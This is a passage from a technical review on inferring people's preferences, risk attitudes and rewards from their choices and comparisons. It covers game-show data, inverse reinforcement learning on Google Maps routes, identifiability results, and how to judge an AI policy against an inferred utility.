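The inferred wealth of the Dutch contestants was about 75,000 euros, roughly three times the median annual household income and far less than most people earn in a lifetime. Contestants therefore seem to judge their winnings partly in isolation, which is closer to a utility over the return than to one over total wealth. Preferences estimated from small laboratory gambles also failed to predict the contestants' choices. Under the utility function that Holt and Laury estimated from their participants, contestants would generally have accepted the banker's first offer, but none of the 151 did.

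As an alternative, Post and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which the reference point adjusts slowly to what happens in the game. They illustrate it with a contestant who has an even chance of winning 25,000 or 75,000 euros, using typical parameters from earlier experiments.

| Reference point | How the person sees the gamble | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000, the average | lose 25,000 or gain 25,000 | 44,169 |
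| 75,000, after bad luck | lose 50,000 or break even | 52,255 |
| 25,000, after good luck | break even or gain 50,000 | 47,745 |

Unlucky and lucky contestants both take more risk than neutral ones, the unlucky because people tend to gamble when facing losses and the lucky because no outcome feels like a loss. In the fitted model, the reference point is a multiple of the current offer, and the multiple depends on how much the average prize has changed over the last two rounds and since the start. The estimates suggest that the reference point lags behind events in all three countries.

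Prospect theory correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility. Always predicting "No Deal" would also be right at least 76% of the time, because each contestant can accept only once. Dutch contestants played 5.2 rounds on average, which makes about 214 decisions from the second round on, where the analysis starts. Prospect theory clearly improves on that baseline, but it has two more parameters than the expected-utility model, and the researchers tested both models on the same decisions they had used to fit them.

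Selection could also explain part of the pattern. Luck is random, but the people still playing in a late round have refused every earlier offer. If cautious contestants tend to leave when large sums are on offer, the winners who remain will be bolder than average, even if winning hasn't changed anyone. Post and colleagues assumed that all contestants in a country had the same preferences, so their model can't separate this selection from a house-money effect. Selection is a less convincing explanation for contestants like Frank, because few people would refuse a sure 6,000 euros in his situation, whatever their history.

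To separate the effect of luck from the effect of stakes, the researchers had students play the game for real money in front of an audience. Each of two experiments had 40 players, who went through the same lucky and unlucky sequences as 40 Dutch contestants. The average prize was about 40 euros in one experiment and 400 in the other. Both groups stopped in round 6.9 on average, although the second group should have stopped much earlier if the size of the sums made contestants cautious. The highest offers that players refused averaged 82.4% and 82.5% of the average remaining prize in the two groups.

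Within each group, expected utility again required a curve that bends sharply as the sums increase. But the second group's curve was roughly the first group's stretched tenfold, so 1,000 euros in the second experiment was treated much like 100 in the first. Because the students came from the same population, this is a serious problem for a single fixed utility function, whether over wealth or over winnings. Choices seem to depend on how a sum compares with what the person had come to expect. Post and colleagues do not reject expected utility altogether, since an unusual utility function that has convex stretches and depends on earlier outcomes could fit better, though such a function would change after a run of luck.

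Post and colleagues review several studies of the show in other countries, which have reached different conclusions. One team found no loss aversion among British contestants under several possible reference points, and estimated that they counted about a year's income as wealth. Another found Italian contestants almost risk-neutral for small sums and risk-averse for large ones, with large differences between individuals. A third, using British and Italian data, found that the ranking of the theories depended heavily on the assumed form of people's errors. But in a comparison of large-prize and small-prize shows within the same country, contestants again responded to stakes relative to the initial level.

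### The superintendent's buses

The rules of a game show fix the probabilities of outcomes, but in most field data the researcher has to estimate them from the same records as the choices. John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines is the classic example. Each month Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided whether to keep or replace the engine in each bus. Waiting saved the cost of a replacement but raised the cost of repairs and the risk of a breakdown.

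Rust had about ten years of monthly odometer readings for 162 buses and the dates of the engine replacements. He treated mileage as the state and estimated from the readings how likely it was to rise by various amounts in a month. A replacement reset it to zero. He then looked for the operating and replacement costs that made Zurcher's decisions most likely under softmax choice. A model in which Zurcher considered future costs fitted better than one in which he considered only the current month's.

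Zurcher made these decisions routinely, with real stakes, so he had plenty of practice. He had also seen the buses accumulate miles, so his beliefs were plausibly close to the estimated probabilities, but the method assumes this agreement and doesn't test it. Rust also assumed that Zurcher minimised expected costs. If Zurcher was especially worried about a breakdown with passengers aboard, that worry would appear in the model as a higher cost of running old engines. The study concerns one person deciding for a company, so the inferred costs describe how he ran the fleet and provide little evidence about his personal attitude to risk.

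### Routes on Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred a reward for every road segment in a network with about 200 million states, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters. They report a 16% to 24% improvement in "route quality".

Quality here means the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The baseline is a set of hand-tuned rules that start from the fastest route and add penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The study also reports overlap, the number of road segments that the recommended and actual routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

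| | Fastest route | Hand-tuned rules | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars worldwide, exact match | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Cars worldwide, overlap | 65.4% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Mopeds and scooters in nine cities, exact match | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |
| Mopeds and scooters in nine cities, overlap | 70.5% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

The 16% improvement for cars is a rise of about seven percentage points in exact matches. The recommended route still differs from the actual one on half of all trips, though some mismatches are unavoidable because two people can take different routes between the same two places. Measured by route overlap, the improvement is only about 4% for cars and 6% for two-wheelers. The 24% figure comes from two-wheelers in nine cities, because the researchers had no worldwide data for them, although the abstract describes the full 16% to 24% range as a global improvement.

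None of these figures measures whether travellers arrived sooner or were happier with their route. A match is good evidence about what a traveller wanted if they chose freely, but these travellers were using the app's navigation, so some may have taken a route because the app recommended it. That would favour whichever system gave the directions.

Much of the improvement comes from giving each road segment its own reward. In the nine cities, the hand-tuned rules matched 42.7% of car trips. A reward based on a simple weighted sum of road features raised this to 45.5%, and separate rewards for each segment raised it to 49.3%. Adding a neural network raised it to 50.3%. The new algorithm contributed much less, performing only 0.4% better than the next-best IRL method for cars. The researchers treated differences as statistically significant at p-values below 0.122, a more lenient threshold than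 the usual 0.05.

These separate rewards often correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a convenient road as private because it had a gate, although nobody ever closed the gate. People kept driving through, so the model learned a large positive reward for the road. That reward improves the recommendations, but it comes from an error in the observer's description of the problem, not from the drivers' preferences. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

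The study also can't reveal anyone's attitude to risk, because its model leaves out chance. In the model, each turn leads to a known road segment with a fixed travel time predicted from past traffic. A driver who avoids a motorway because it is occasionally jammed for an hour therefore appears to dislike the motorway itself.

Rawat and Rust present the study as an example of recommendations that follow people's inferred preferences. Tran, Bui and Mai are more cautious about such results in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, with a search that ran to August 2026. They stress that a reward that reproduces today's trips may poorly predict responses to a toll or a closed road. Success on trips held out from training supports predictions only for similar people, on the same network, with the kinds of actions in the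 data. To test whether a method has recovered the preferences themselves, researchers need real interventions or data with known true parameters. Tran and colleagues found that evidence from real interventions and from applying a model to a different network is still limited.

### Control, stakes and selection

Experimenters can control the odds in a laboratory, but they do not always tell participants what those odds are. The balloon and driving experiments both left people to work out the odds, so their choices reflect both their beliefs about the odds and their attitudes to risk. The television show is better controlled in this respect because contestants can see every remaining prize. They can also discuss each offer with a friend or relative, which makes simple misunderstandings less likely but means that the inferred preferences may be those of a couple or family.

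Holt and Laury found that much larger real payoffs made people more cautious, whereas the tenfold increase in stakes in the classroom game made no visible difference. With only 40 players at each level, the classroom experiments could have missed a moderate effect, but they give stronger evidence that any effect is smaller than the steep curves fitted to each group would imply.

Large field samples do not necessarily provide much information about each person. A Dutch contestant made about four decisions that entered the analysis, mostly refusals of poor offers. These are too few to infer an individual utility function, so Post and colleagues estimated one for each country. Each driver in the simulator produced about 40 segments of behaviour in a minute, enough for an individual model, though the model describes only how that person followed a car. Barnes and colleagues had far more data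 but fitted their rewards by region. These rewards predicted less accurately outside the region they were fitted to, which could reflect local tastes, roads or map errors.

Participants in all these studies differ from the general population in ways that could affect the results. The ten drivers were too few to show how common any attitude is. Dutch contestants first had to win a quiz, and before the last question the two remaining players could leave with a prize worth at least 20,000 euros. The most cautious people may have left then. American producers chose contestants partly for their looks and personality. The Google data exclude people who don't use navigation, and the researchers removed trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length. Some of the removed trips may have included deliberate detours, which would have been evidence of what the travellers valued.

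Other researchers can't reanalyse the Google trip data because privacy rules prevent its release. Post and colleagues have archived their contestants' data publicly, and Singh and colleagues have published their driving data and code. Anyone could use the driving data to run the missing comparison with a risk-neutral driver who misjudges the odds.

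## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

In the job-and-venture problem, a person with square-root utility takes the venture because of the offer that follows. A second person with the same utility, who does not look ahead, takes the job and then gambles when the offer comes. An observer who assumes that people plan ahead can still explain both choices as optimal, using a power utility x^γ with any γ below about 0.39. The second person's true γ is 0.5, so the observer overestimates their risk aversion and cannot detect the error from these choices.

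The observer could detect the error by offering the person a single choice with no later steps. If the choice is between a sure 30 euros and a 50% chance of 150, the short-sighted person gambles, whereas anyone with a γ below 0.39 takes the 30. But the observer has no reason to run this test unless they already suspect short-sightedness.

### Preferences and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, work out what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how the person plans. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

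Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p return π whatever reward function it receives. So even knowing a person's whole policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

The most troublesome alternative is the exact opposite of the truth. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

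(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so if (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) fits it equally well. Suppose that someone takes a certain 150 euros over a certain 50. Here are four pairs that explain the choice.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| picks the best action | more money is better |
| picks the worst action | less money is better |
| picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |
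| does what this person does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |

Watching the person in other environments reduces the ambiguities discussed earlier, such as potential shaping, but not this one, because each of the four explanations would also fit any new behaviour.

An adviser who can't rule out −R can't guarantee a small loss. Suppose the best and worst policies under R differ by D in total reward. Under −R they swap places, so a policy that falls x short of the best under R falls D − x short under −R. At least one of these losses is D/2 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

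### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and the theory that a person hates money but always picks the worst action by their own utility function seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition. They treat a theory as a utility function paired with a rule for choosing actions, and measure its complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

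Running p on R gives π, so any pair (p, R) that fits the policy also specifies it, and cannot be much simpler than it. The last two explanations in the table consist of little more than the policy, since a few extra lines of code turn π into "does π whatever the rewards". These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest available. The money-hater explanation, (−p, −R), needs only the program for (p, R) and two minus signs. By their Proposition 8, the two lengths differ by at most a constant c, which depends on the programming language and is small in any language that can express such operations briefly.

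Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would call reasonable is much longer than the empty ones. It would have to record the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear the opposing argument. An observer who rejected this conjecture would still have to rule out the money-hater, because the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

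As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, nobody believes that their neighbours hate money and always fail to avoid it. They point out that people often agree about each other's aims, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and suggest looking for a small set that would let an observer infer the rest from data.

Utility learning already makes some assumptions about the person. Lazzati and Metelli require U to increase, which rules out anyone who prefers less money, and they require the person to maximise expected utility, which specifies how the person plans. The short-sighted person from the start of this section satisfies the first requirement but violates the second. A weaker assumption about planning is possible, such as that the person maximises expected utility but may look only a few stages ahead. Under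 that assumption, the choice between 30 euros and the gamble is informative.

### Getting evidence about the planner

Asking people about their mistakes can help, but only if the observer assumes that their answers express what they want. If someone takes the job, hears about the later offer and says "I should have thought of that", an observer who makes this assumption has a reason to blame their planning. Without it, the remark is just more behaviour that the money-hater's planner could also produce. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

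Another approach assumes that a person has the same biases in every task and learns the planner from many tasks. If the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, they can learn the planner from the person's choices there, then use it to infer rewards in other tasks. The same approach would work for utilities. A person's answers to single gambles could establish their utility curve, and their choices in longer problems would then show how far ahead they look.

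In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated demonstrators planned, including biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. One version learned from tasks with known rewards. In another, without known rewards, the network started out close to rational and then adapted to the behaviour. Learning how the demonstrators planned could give more accurate reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers will need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

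### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Most observers assume softmax choice. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. One of their results covers a version of softmax choice in which people value each action as if they would make no errors later.

Suppose the observer knows the true transition model and discount factor, assumes this rule, and finds a reward function that reproduces the person's choice frequencies exactly. Suppose also that the person actually follows a different rule, under which every action has a positive probability and the most frequent actions in each state are exactly the best ones. Then the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

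Under the inferred reward, an action's value rises with how often the person chooses it. The actions with the highest inferred value are therefore the ones the person chooses most often, which by assumption are the truly best ones.

A person who picks the best action 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random therefore doesn't mislead the observer, but someone with a habitual mistake does, because the observer will read the habit as a preference. The guarantee also covers only the best policies in the problem the observer watched, and the sizes of the inferred rewards may be badly wrong. It requires a reward function flexible enough to match any pattern of choice frequencies. A utility curve over returns has far fewer free parameters, so in most problems no curve would match the frequencies exactly, and the argument would not apply.

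Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose that a farmer chooses between two crops that cost the same to plant. The first yields a reward of 10 at the next stage, and the second yields 9.5 a stage later. The farmer's discount factor is 0.9, so the first crop is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.81 × 9.5 = 1.305 more. With a noise scale of 1, the farmer plants it 79% of the time. An observer who knows about the 10 but assumes a discount factor of 0.8 solves

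0.8 × 10 − 0.64 × x = 1.305

and gets x = 10.46. This fits the farmer's choices perfectly. But if a new variety of the second crop ripened as fast as the first, the observer would recommend it, and the farmer would prefer the first.

Inference that assumes softmax choice is also fragile when a person is close to indifferent. If the noise scale is 1 and someone picks A over B 50.25% of the time, the observer infers that A is worth 0.01 more. At 49.75%, the observer would infer that B is worth 0.01 more. Since the unit of reward is arbitrary, these two reward functions are opposites, and a slight habit of picking the option on the left could lead the observer to infer the wrong one. The person loses little reward from the mistake in this choice, but would lose much more if the observer applied the inferred reward where A and B come in larger amounts. In a follow-up paper, Skalse and Abate conclude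 that very mild errors in the assumed model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Comparing recorded behaviour

People can also reveal their preferences by judging behaviour instead of acting. AI developers often show someone two short clips of a system at work, ask which is better, and infer a reward function from many such answers. This inference also requires a model of how the person chooses. In all three models below, each clip has a score, and the probability that the person prefers one clip is the same S-shaped logistic function of its score minus the other clip's score.

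The usual model scores a clip by its **summed reward**, Σ r(s,a). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) instead proposes that people prefer the clip with less **regret**, Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a)], which is the total by which its actions fall short of the best ones available. The paper gives the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall, in a clip that ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car heading for a wall swerves and only scrapes it. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

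*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies a third score, which adds a future value to the summed reward: Σ r(s,a) + V(last state). V is the value the person expects after the last state, whether or not they are right.

Knox and colleagues mention lottery tickets as a case where the models disagree. Suppose a ticket costs 2 euros and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000 euros. The average prize is 1 euro, so buying loses 1 euro on average. The table gives the scores of four clips, with regret as a negative number so that higher is always better. The last column is for someone who thinks the chance of winning is 1 in 200.

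| Clip | Summed reward | Regret, true odds | Future value, true odds | Future value, believed odds of 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| buys, clip ends before the draw | −2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| buys and loses | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| buys and wins | 998 | −1 | 998 | 998 |

The regret column describes a person who judges decisions rather than luck. About 73% of the time, this person will prefer the clip of someone not buying to the clip of someone winning. An observer who assumed that preferences follow summed reward would have to conclude that the person would rather have nothing than 998 euros.

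If a person judges by results but the observer assumes regret, the observer's model gives the winning and losing clips the same score. The person prefers the winning clip to not buying, and not buying to the losing clip, so the model can't fit both preferences. Its estimate will depend on how often each clip appears. If the experimenter shows wins as often as losses, buying a ticket will seem about as good as not buying.

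Knox and colleagues suspect that people can pick out either the better decision or the better result, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they do. An experimenter could therefore ask explicitly for one or the other and then use the matching model.

### What people's comparisons show

Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons for a grid world, a simple simulated task in which an agent moves between squares. The regret model predicted these comparisons better than summed reward did. Reward functions inferred with the regret model also led to policies that served human preferences better.

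Their task involved no chance, so these results can't show how people judge a lucky gamble. They also give little guidance on choosing between regret and future value. Without chance, the sum inside the regret formula simplifies to

V(first state) − [Σ r(s,a) + V(last state)].

Regret and future value make the same predictions unless the two clips start in different states or the person's expectations are wrong.

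Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. Comparisons based on summed reward do not always do so, for example when people choose without noise. But the regret model assumes that the person can recognise the best action. Marklund and Van Roy give a counterexample in which a robot searches a grid for treasure, and the person mistakenly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. An observer who knows the true layout and assumes that the person chooses by regret infers a large reward at the left edge.

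The future-value model can treat this preference as a belief. Marklund and Van Roy support it with a theorem that has two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete, infinite futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person compares clips by imagining a continuation of each, under one fixed policy and transition model whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting state. The theorem then has two parts:

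- Some pair (r, V) represents the person's comparisons of clips through the score Σ r + V(last state).
- In every such pair, r also represents their preferences over complete futures.

The difference between two clips' scores can reflect only the reward even when the viewer's imagined policy and transitions are completely wrong. In the lottery example, someone pays 2 euros for a ticket in one clip and receives the same ticket as a gift in the other. Both clips end with the person holding a ticket, so whatever the viewer believes about the odds adds the same amount to both scores. The scores therefore differ by 2, which comes entirely from the reward.

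The theorem requires comparisons of every kind, including those between clips with different starting points. If all the clips started in the same state and the transitions were deterministic, the observer could add a shaping term to r, subtract the same function from V, and predict the same answers.

Marklund and Van Roy also analyze the case where the person and the observer use different models. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons then guarantee a reward function that matches the person's preferences, assuming the observer knows the true transition model where needed.

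| How the person really judges | Observer assumes summed reward | Observer assumes regret | Observer assumes future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| summed reward | yes | no | yes |
| regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| regret, with wrong beliefs | no | no | no |
| future value | no | no | yes |

The "no" in the first row comes from an example in which a robot can stay in a good state or move to a bad one. Staying earns slightly less at that step than moving, but in the bad state the robot loses 1 at every step. A person who judges one-step clips by summed reward prefers the clip in which the robot moves. An observer who assumes the person judges by regret infers that moving is the better decision, so the robot moves to the bad state.

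Assuming future value is the safest choice in this table, because summed reward is the special case in which V is zero everywhere. But it fails in the third row, and the data of Knox and colleagues don't settle whether people fit that row. Marklund and Van Roy tested their method only on simulated people. Two wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through the walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale. Showing only clips that end in the same state sped up learning, because the person's expectations then cancel out.

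### When the person has the odds wrong

Ordinary choices do not separate wants from beliefs in this way. Rawat and Rust calculate that in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions in each, choice frequencies provide 20 independent numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities has 300 entries. The observer must also infer the rewards from the same 20 numbers. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and note that even methods that never estimate a transition model depend on it.

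The observer can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust's example is *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), a study of professional players. It assumes that a server wants to win the current service game and gets a reward of 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. With only two outcomes, attitudes to risk can't explain the server's choices. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve to the left, to the right or at the receiver's body is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

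The researchers found that the top players could do much better against the same opponents. By their estimate, choosing the best direction for every serve would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. This assumes that Djokovic would not notice and adapt, and the researchers don't advise players to try this strategy. They attribute the shortfall mainly to wrong beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses, and much less to an inability to work out the best serve.

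That conclusion depends on the assumed reward. Imagine a second serve, where a miss loses the point. A risky serve lands in 70% of the time and then wins 75% of points, for an overall chance of 52.5%. A safe serve lands in 90% of the time and then wins half the points, which makes 45%. A server who uses both equally often seems to find them equally good. If winning is all they want, they must believe that the risky serve lands in only 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. But they may know the true figure and hate the embarrassment of a double fault. If each one costs them k, in units of a point, the two serves are equally good when

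0.525 − 0.3k = 0.45 − 0.1k,

which gives k = 0.375. The choices of serve alone can't distinguish the misinformed server from the embarrassed one.

The inferred beliefs also depend on the assumed planner. Anderson and colleagues compared models of servers who think ahead to the end of the game, to the end of the point, or not beyond the current serve. For ten pairings of elite players, they used a statistical criterion to choose among these models and a purely descriptive one. The end-of-point model came out best four times, the current-serve model three times, the descriptive model twice and the end-of-game model once. The end-of-game model usually lost because it required servers to be too pessimistic about their own chances. The researchers could recognise excessive pessimism because they had a record of how the points turned out. However, their method fits choices and outcomes together,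 so the estimated beliefs are a compromise between what the servers' choices imply and what actually happened.

An observer trying to infer a person's utility curve has to establish that person's beliefs about the odds separately. Outside the laboratory, asking people how likely they think each outcome is would at least show whether their answers differ from the true odds.

### Mistaking means for ends

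A chess player who only wants to win will often prefer clips in which their side captures the opponent's queen. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a good observer should still infer a reward for winning and none for the capture, because the player values the capture only for what it leads to. Suppose that capturing the queen raises the player's chance of winning from 60% to 90%. The future-value model can assign the difference of 0.3 to V, but an observer who assumes summed reward must attribute it to the reward for the capture. Marklund and Van Roy cite a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues as evidence that this happens in practice. In that study, the reward functions inferred with the summed-reward model reflected rewards that were still to come.

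In a later paper, Marklund, Alex Infanger and Van Roy argue that even a slight mixture of means and ends can lead to very bad policies. A small example shows how. Somebody wants a robot to open a door, which pays 1 and ends the task. The robot first has to pick up a key, which has no value in itself. An observer wrongly infers a small reward x for picking up the key. If the robot can also drop the key, it can collect x again and again. With a discount factor β, doing this for ever is worth x/(1 − β²), while picking up the key once and opening the door is worth x + β. The endless loop is better when

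x > (1 − β²)/β.

For β = 0.99, this is just over 0.02, so an error of about 2% of the true prize is enough to make the robot play with the key forever, and the person gets nothing. If the robot is more patient, an even smaller error is enough. Potential shaping avoids this because it subtracts the value of holding the key when the robot drops it.

Utility learning avoids this mistake, because the observer counts the known rewards and has no reason to conclude that a player in the survey problem enjoys the High level for its own sake. But people usually want euros as a means to something else too. Someone who owes 1,000 euros in rent may have a utility curve that rises steeply just below 1,000 and flattens above it. The observer could infer that curve correctly and predict the person's choices well until the rent changed.

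## Judging an AI policy with an inferred utility

Someone who lets an AI system make decisions for them may want to know whether it takes the risks they would take themselves. An observer who knows the person's utility function U can check this by calculating non-compatibility with the AI's policy π in place of the person's:

shortfall = J*(U) − J(π, U).

Here J(π, U) is the expected utility of the returns under the AI's policy, and J*(U) is the highest expected utility any policy could achieve. If the observer can run the AI in a simulator, J(π, U) is easy to estimate. After 10,000 simulated episodes, the standard error is at most 0.5% of the utility scale, so most of the uncertainty comes from U.

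### When the higher average is worse

Developers often score a policy by its average return, which is the right measure only for a risk-neutral person. In the job-and-venture problem (a sure 100 euros or an even chance of 300, followed by the usual offer), an AI that maximises the average return takes the venture and always gambles. The table compares three policies for a person with square-root utility.

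| Policy | Average return | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture, then always gamble (the AI) | 225.00 | 12.70 | 161.2 |
| Venture, then gamble only if it succeeded | 212.50 | 13.17 | 173.4 |
| Job, then gamble | 175.00 | 12.91 | 166.6 |

The AI's policy earns the most on average but suits this person least. It leaves them with nothing a quarter of the time, and to them it is worth about 12 euros less than the best policy. Even the job would suit them better, although it earns 50 euros less on average.

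### How far apart two utilities are

Lazzati and Metelli measure the disagreement between two utilities by

d_all(U₁, U₂) = the largest value of |J(π, U₁) − J(π, U₂)| over all policies π.

If d_all is small, replacing the true utility with the inferred one changes every policy's value only slightly. But the two utilities can still have different optimal policies. The example behind their Proposition 4.1, on predicting behaviour after the odds change, illustrates this. A person chooses once between two actions, here called wide and narrow. Later the odds change and the narrow action becomes a long shot.

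| Action | Return 0 | Return 0.25 | Return 0.75 | Return 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Narrow | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Long shot | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The person takes the wide action over the narrow one. The scale is fixed by U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 2, although a return of 2 can't occur here. The choice implies that

¼[U(0.25) + U(0.75) + U(1)] ≥ ½[U(0.25) + U(0.75)],

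which simplifies to U(1) ≥ U(0.25) + U(0.75). Both of the following utilities satisfy this condition.

| Utility | U(0.25) | U(0.75) | U(1) | Value of wide | Value of long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U₁ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.505 | 0.597 |
| U₂ | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.748 | 0.597 |

Suppose an AI acting for this person after the change takes the long shot. This choice is right if the person's utility is U₁ and wrong if it is U₂.

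The two utilities differ only at a return of 0.75, by 0.97. In the original problem, no policy reaches that return more than half the time, so d_all is 0.485. After the change, no policy reaches it more than a quarter of the time, so d_all falls to about 0.243. By this measure, the utilities are closer together in the problem where their best actions differ. Because a comparison involves two policies, a verdict is safe only if the gap between them exceeds 2 × d_all. In the changed problem that threshold is 0.485, and the gaps are only 0.092 and 0.151.

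d_all can also be large between two utilities that recommend the same actions. If we halve all three values of U₂, the resulting utility recommends the same action as U₂ in every problem whose returns are at most 1, but its d_all from U₂ is 0.374, more than the distance between U₁ and U₂. The two utilities differ only in scale, and the distance between them disappears if the observer rescales each one so that the highest possible return has a utility of 1.

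### An open verdict and the question that settles it

The observer does not have to pick a single utility before judging the AI. Under any utility, the long shot is better than the wide action by

0.3U(1) − ¼[U(0.25) + U(0.75) + U(1)] = 0.05U(1) − ¼[U(0.25) + U(0.75)].

The person's earlier choice limits the sum U(0.25) + U(0.75) to between 0 and U(1), and U(1) is below 2. If the sum is close to 0 and U(1) is close to 2, the AI's advantage is almost 0.1. If the sum equals U(1), the advantage is −0.2U(1), which can be almost −0.4. The advantage could be positive or negative, so the person's choice doesn't show whether the AI served them well.

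Suppose the observer now asks whether the person would prefer a sure return of 0.75 or an even chance of 1 or 0. If the person chooses the sure 0.75, U(0.75) is at least half of U(1). The AI's advantage is then at most 0.05U(1) − 0.125U(1) = −0.075U(1), so the long shot is worse under every remaining utility. The long shot is worth 0.3U(1) and the wide action is worth between 0.375U(1) and 0.5U(1), so the AI achieves between 60% and 80% of the expected utility it could have achieved.

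If the person instead chooses the even chance, the range does not narrow. The advantage can still be anywhere from almost −0.4 to almost 0.1, because U(0.75) could be just under half of U(1), with U(0.25) only slightly lower, or both could be near zero.

A better question comes from simplifying the comparison itself. Both actions give at least a 25% chance of a return of 1, and expected utility lets us cancel what they share. What remains is a 5% chance of 1 against a 25% chance each of 0.25 and 0.75. Doubling all of these chances gives a simple choice:

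- a 10% chance of 1, and otherwise nothing
- an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75

Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the 10% chance should also want the long shot, and anyone who prefers the even chance should want the wide action. Either answer settles the verdict. (If a return of 1 is 1,000 euros, most people would presumably take the even chance of 250 or 750.)

### Reporting a range

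In larger problems, linear programming gives this range for the AI's policy and any given alternative. The AI's policy is better than the alternative for anyone who could have made the observed choices if both ends of the range are positive, and worse for all of them if both are negative. If the ends have opposite signs, the observer needs more evidence.

Economists have developed similar bounds for predicting what people would choose from options they have not yet been offered. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, give the example of a streaming service that wants to know how many users would watch a title if the service added certain other titles. They allow the distribution of tastes to take any form and use linear programs to compute the lowest and highest viewing probabilities that fit the recorded choices. Because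 those choices are only a sample, they also estimate the limits' statistical error, under conditions that rule out ties between solutions. Their bounds concern a population, or one person whose tastes vary with mood, so they would need adapting to judge a policy for someone with a fixed utility.

Scheid and colleagues warn that an analyst who replaces the full range of preferences with a finite grid can get an interval that is too narrow. The same mistake is easy to make with utilities. If an observer tries only the linear, square and cube utilities on the long shot, all three fit the person's first choice, though the linear one makes it a tie. Under all three, the AI's action is worse, so the observer would wrongly report that it is certain to be worse. Among power utilities, the long shot is better only if the exponent is above about 5.6. Someone with that exponent would need a sure 0.88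 to give up an even chance of 1 or 0.

### How likely the AI is to be wrong

A range gives such an extreme utility as much weight as an ordinary one. An observer who assumes a prior can report a probability instead. Suppose that all increasing values of U(0.25), U(0.75) and U(1) are equally likely beforehand. Whether the AI's long shot is better depends only on the ratios U(0.25)/U(1) and U(0.75)/U(1). After the person has chosen the wide action, the possible pairs of ratios form a triangle with an area of 0.25. The long shot is better only in a corner with an area of 0.01, so the probability that the AI is right is 4%.

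If the person then turns down the sure 0.75, the probability rises to 8%, although the range stays the same. A prior that favoured mild curves would make both figures much smaller.

In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) apply this idea when the rewards are unknown. They use four steps to find a limit that the AI's shortfall is unlikely to exceed.

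1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior distribution, given the person's demonstrations and assuming softmax choice.
2. For each reward function, compute how far the AI's policy falls short of the best one.
3. Sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest.
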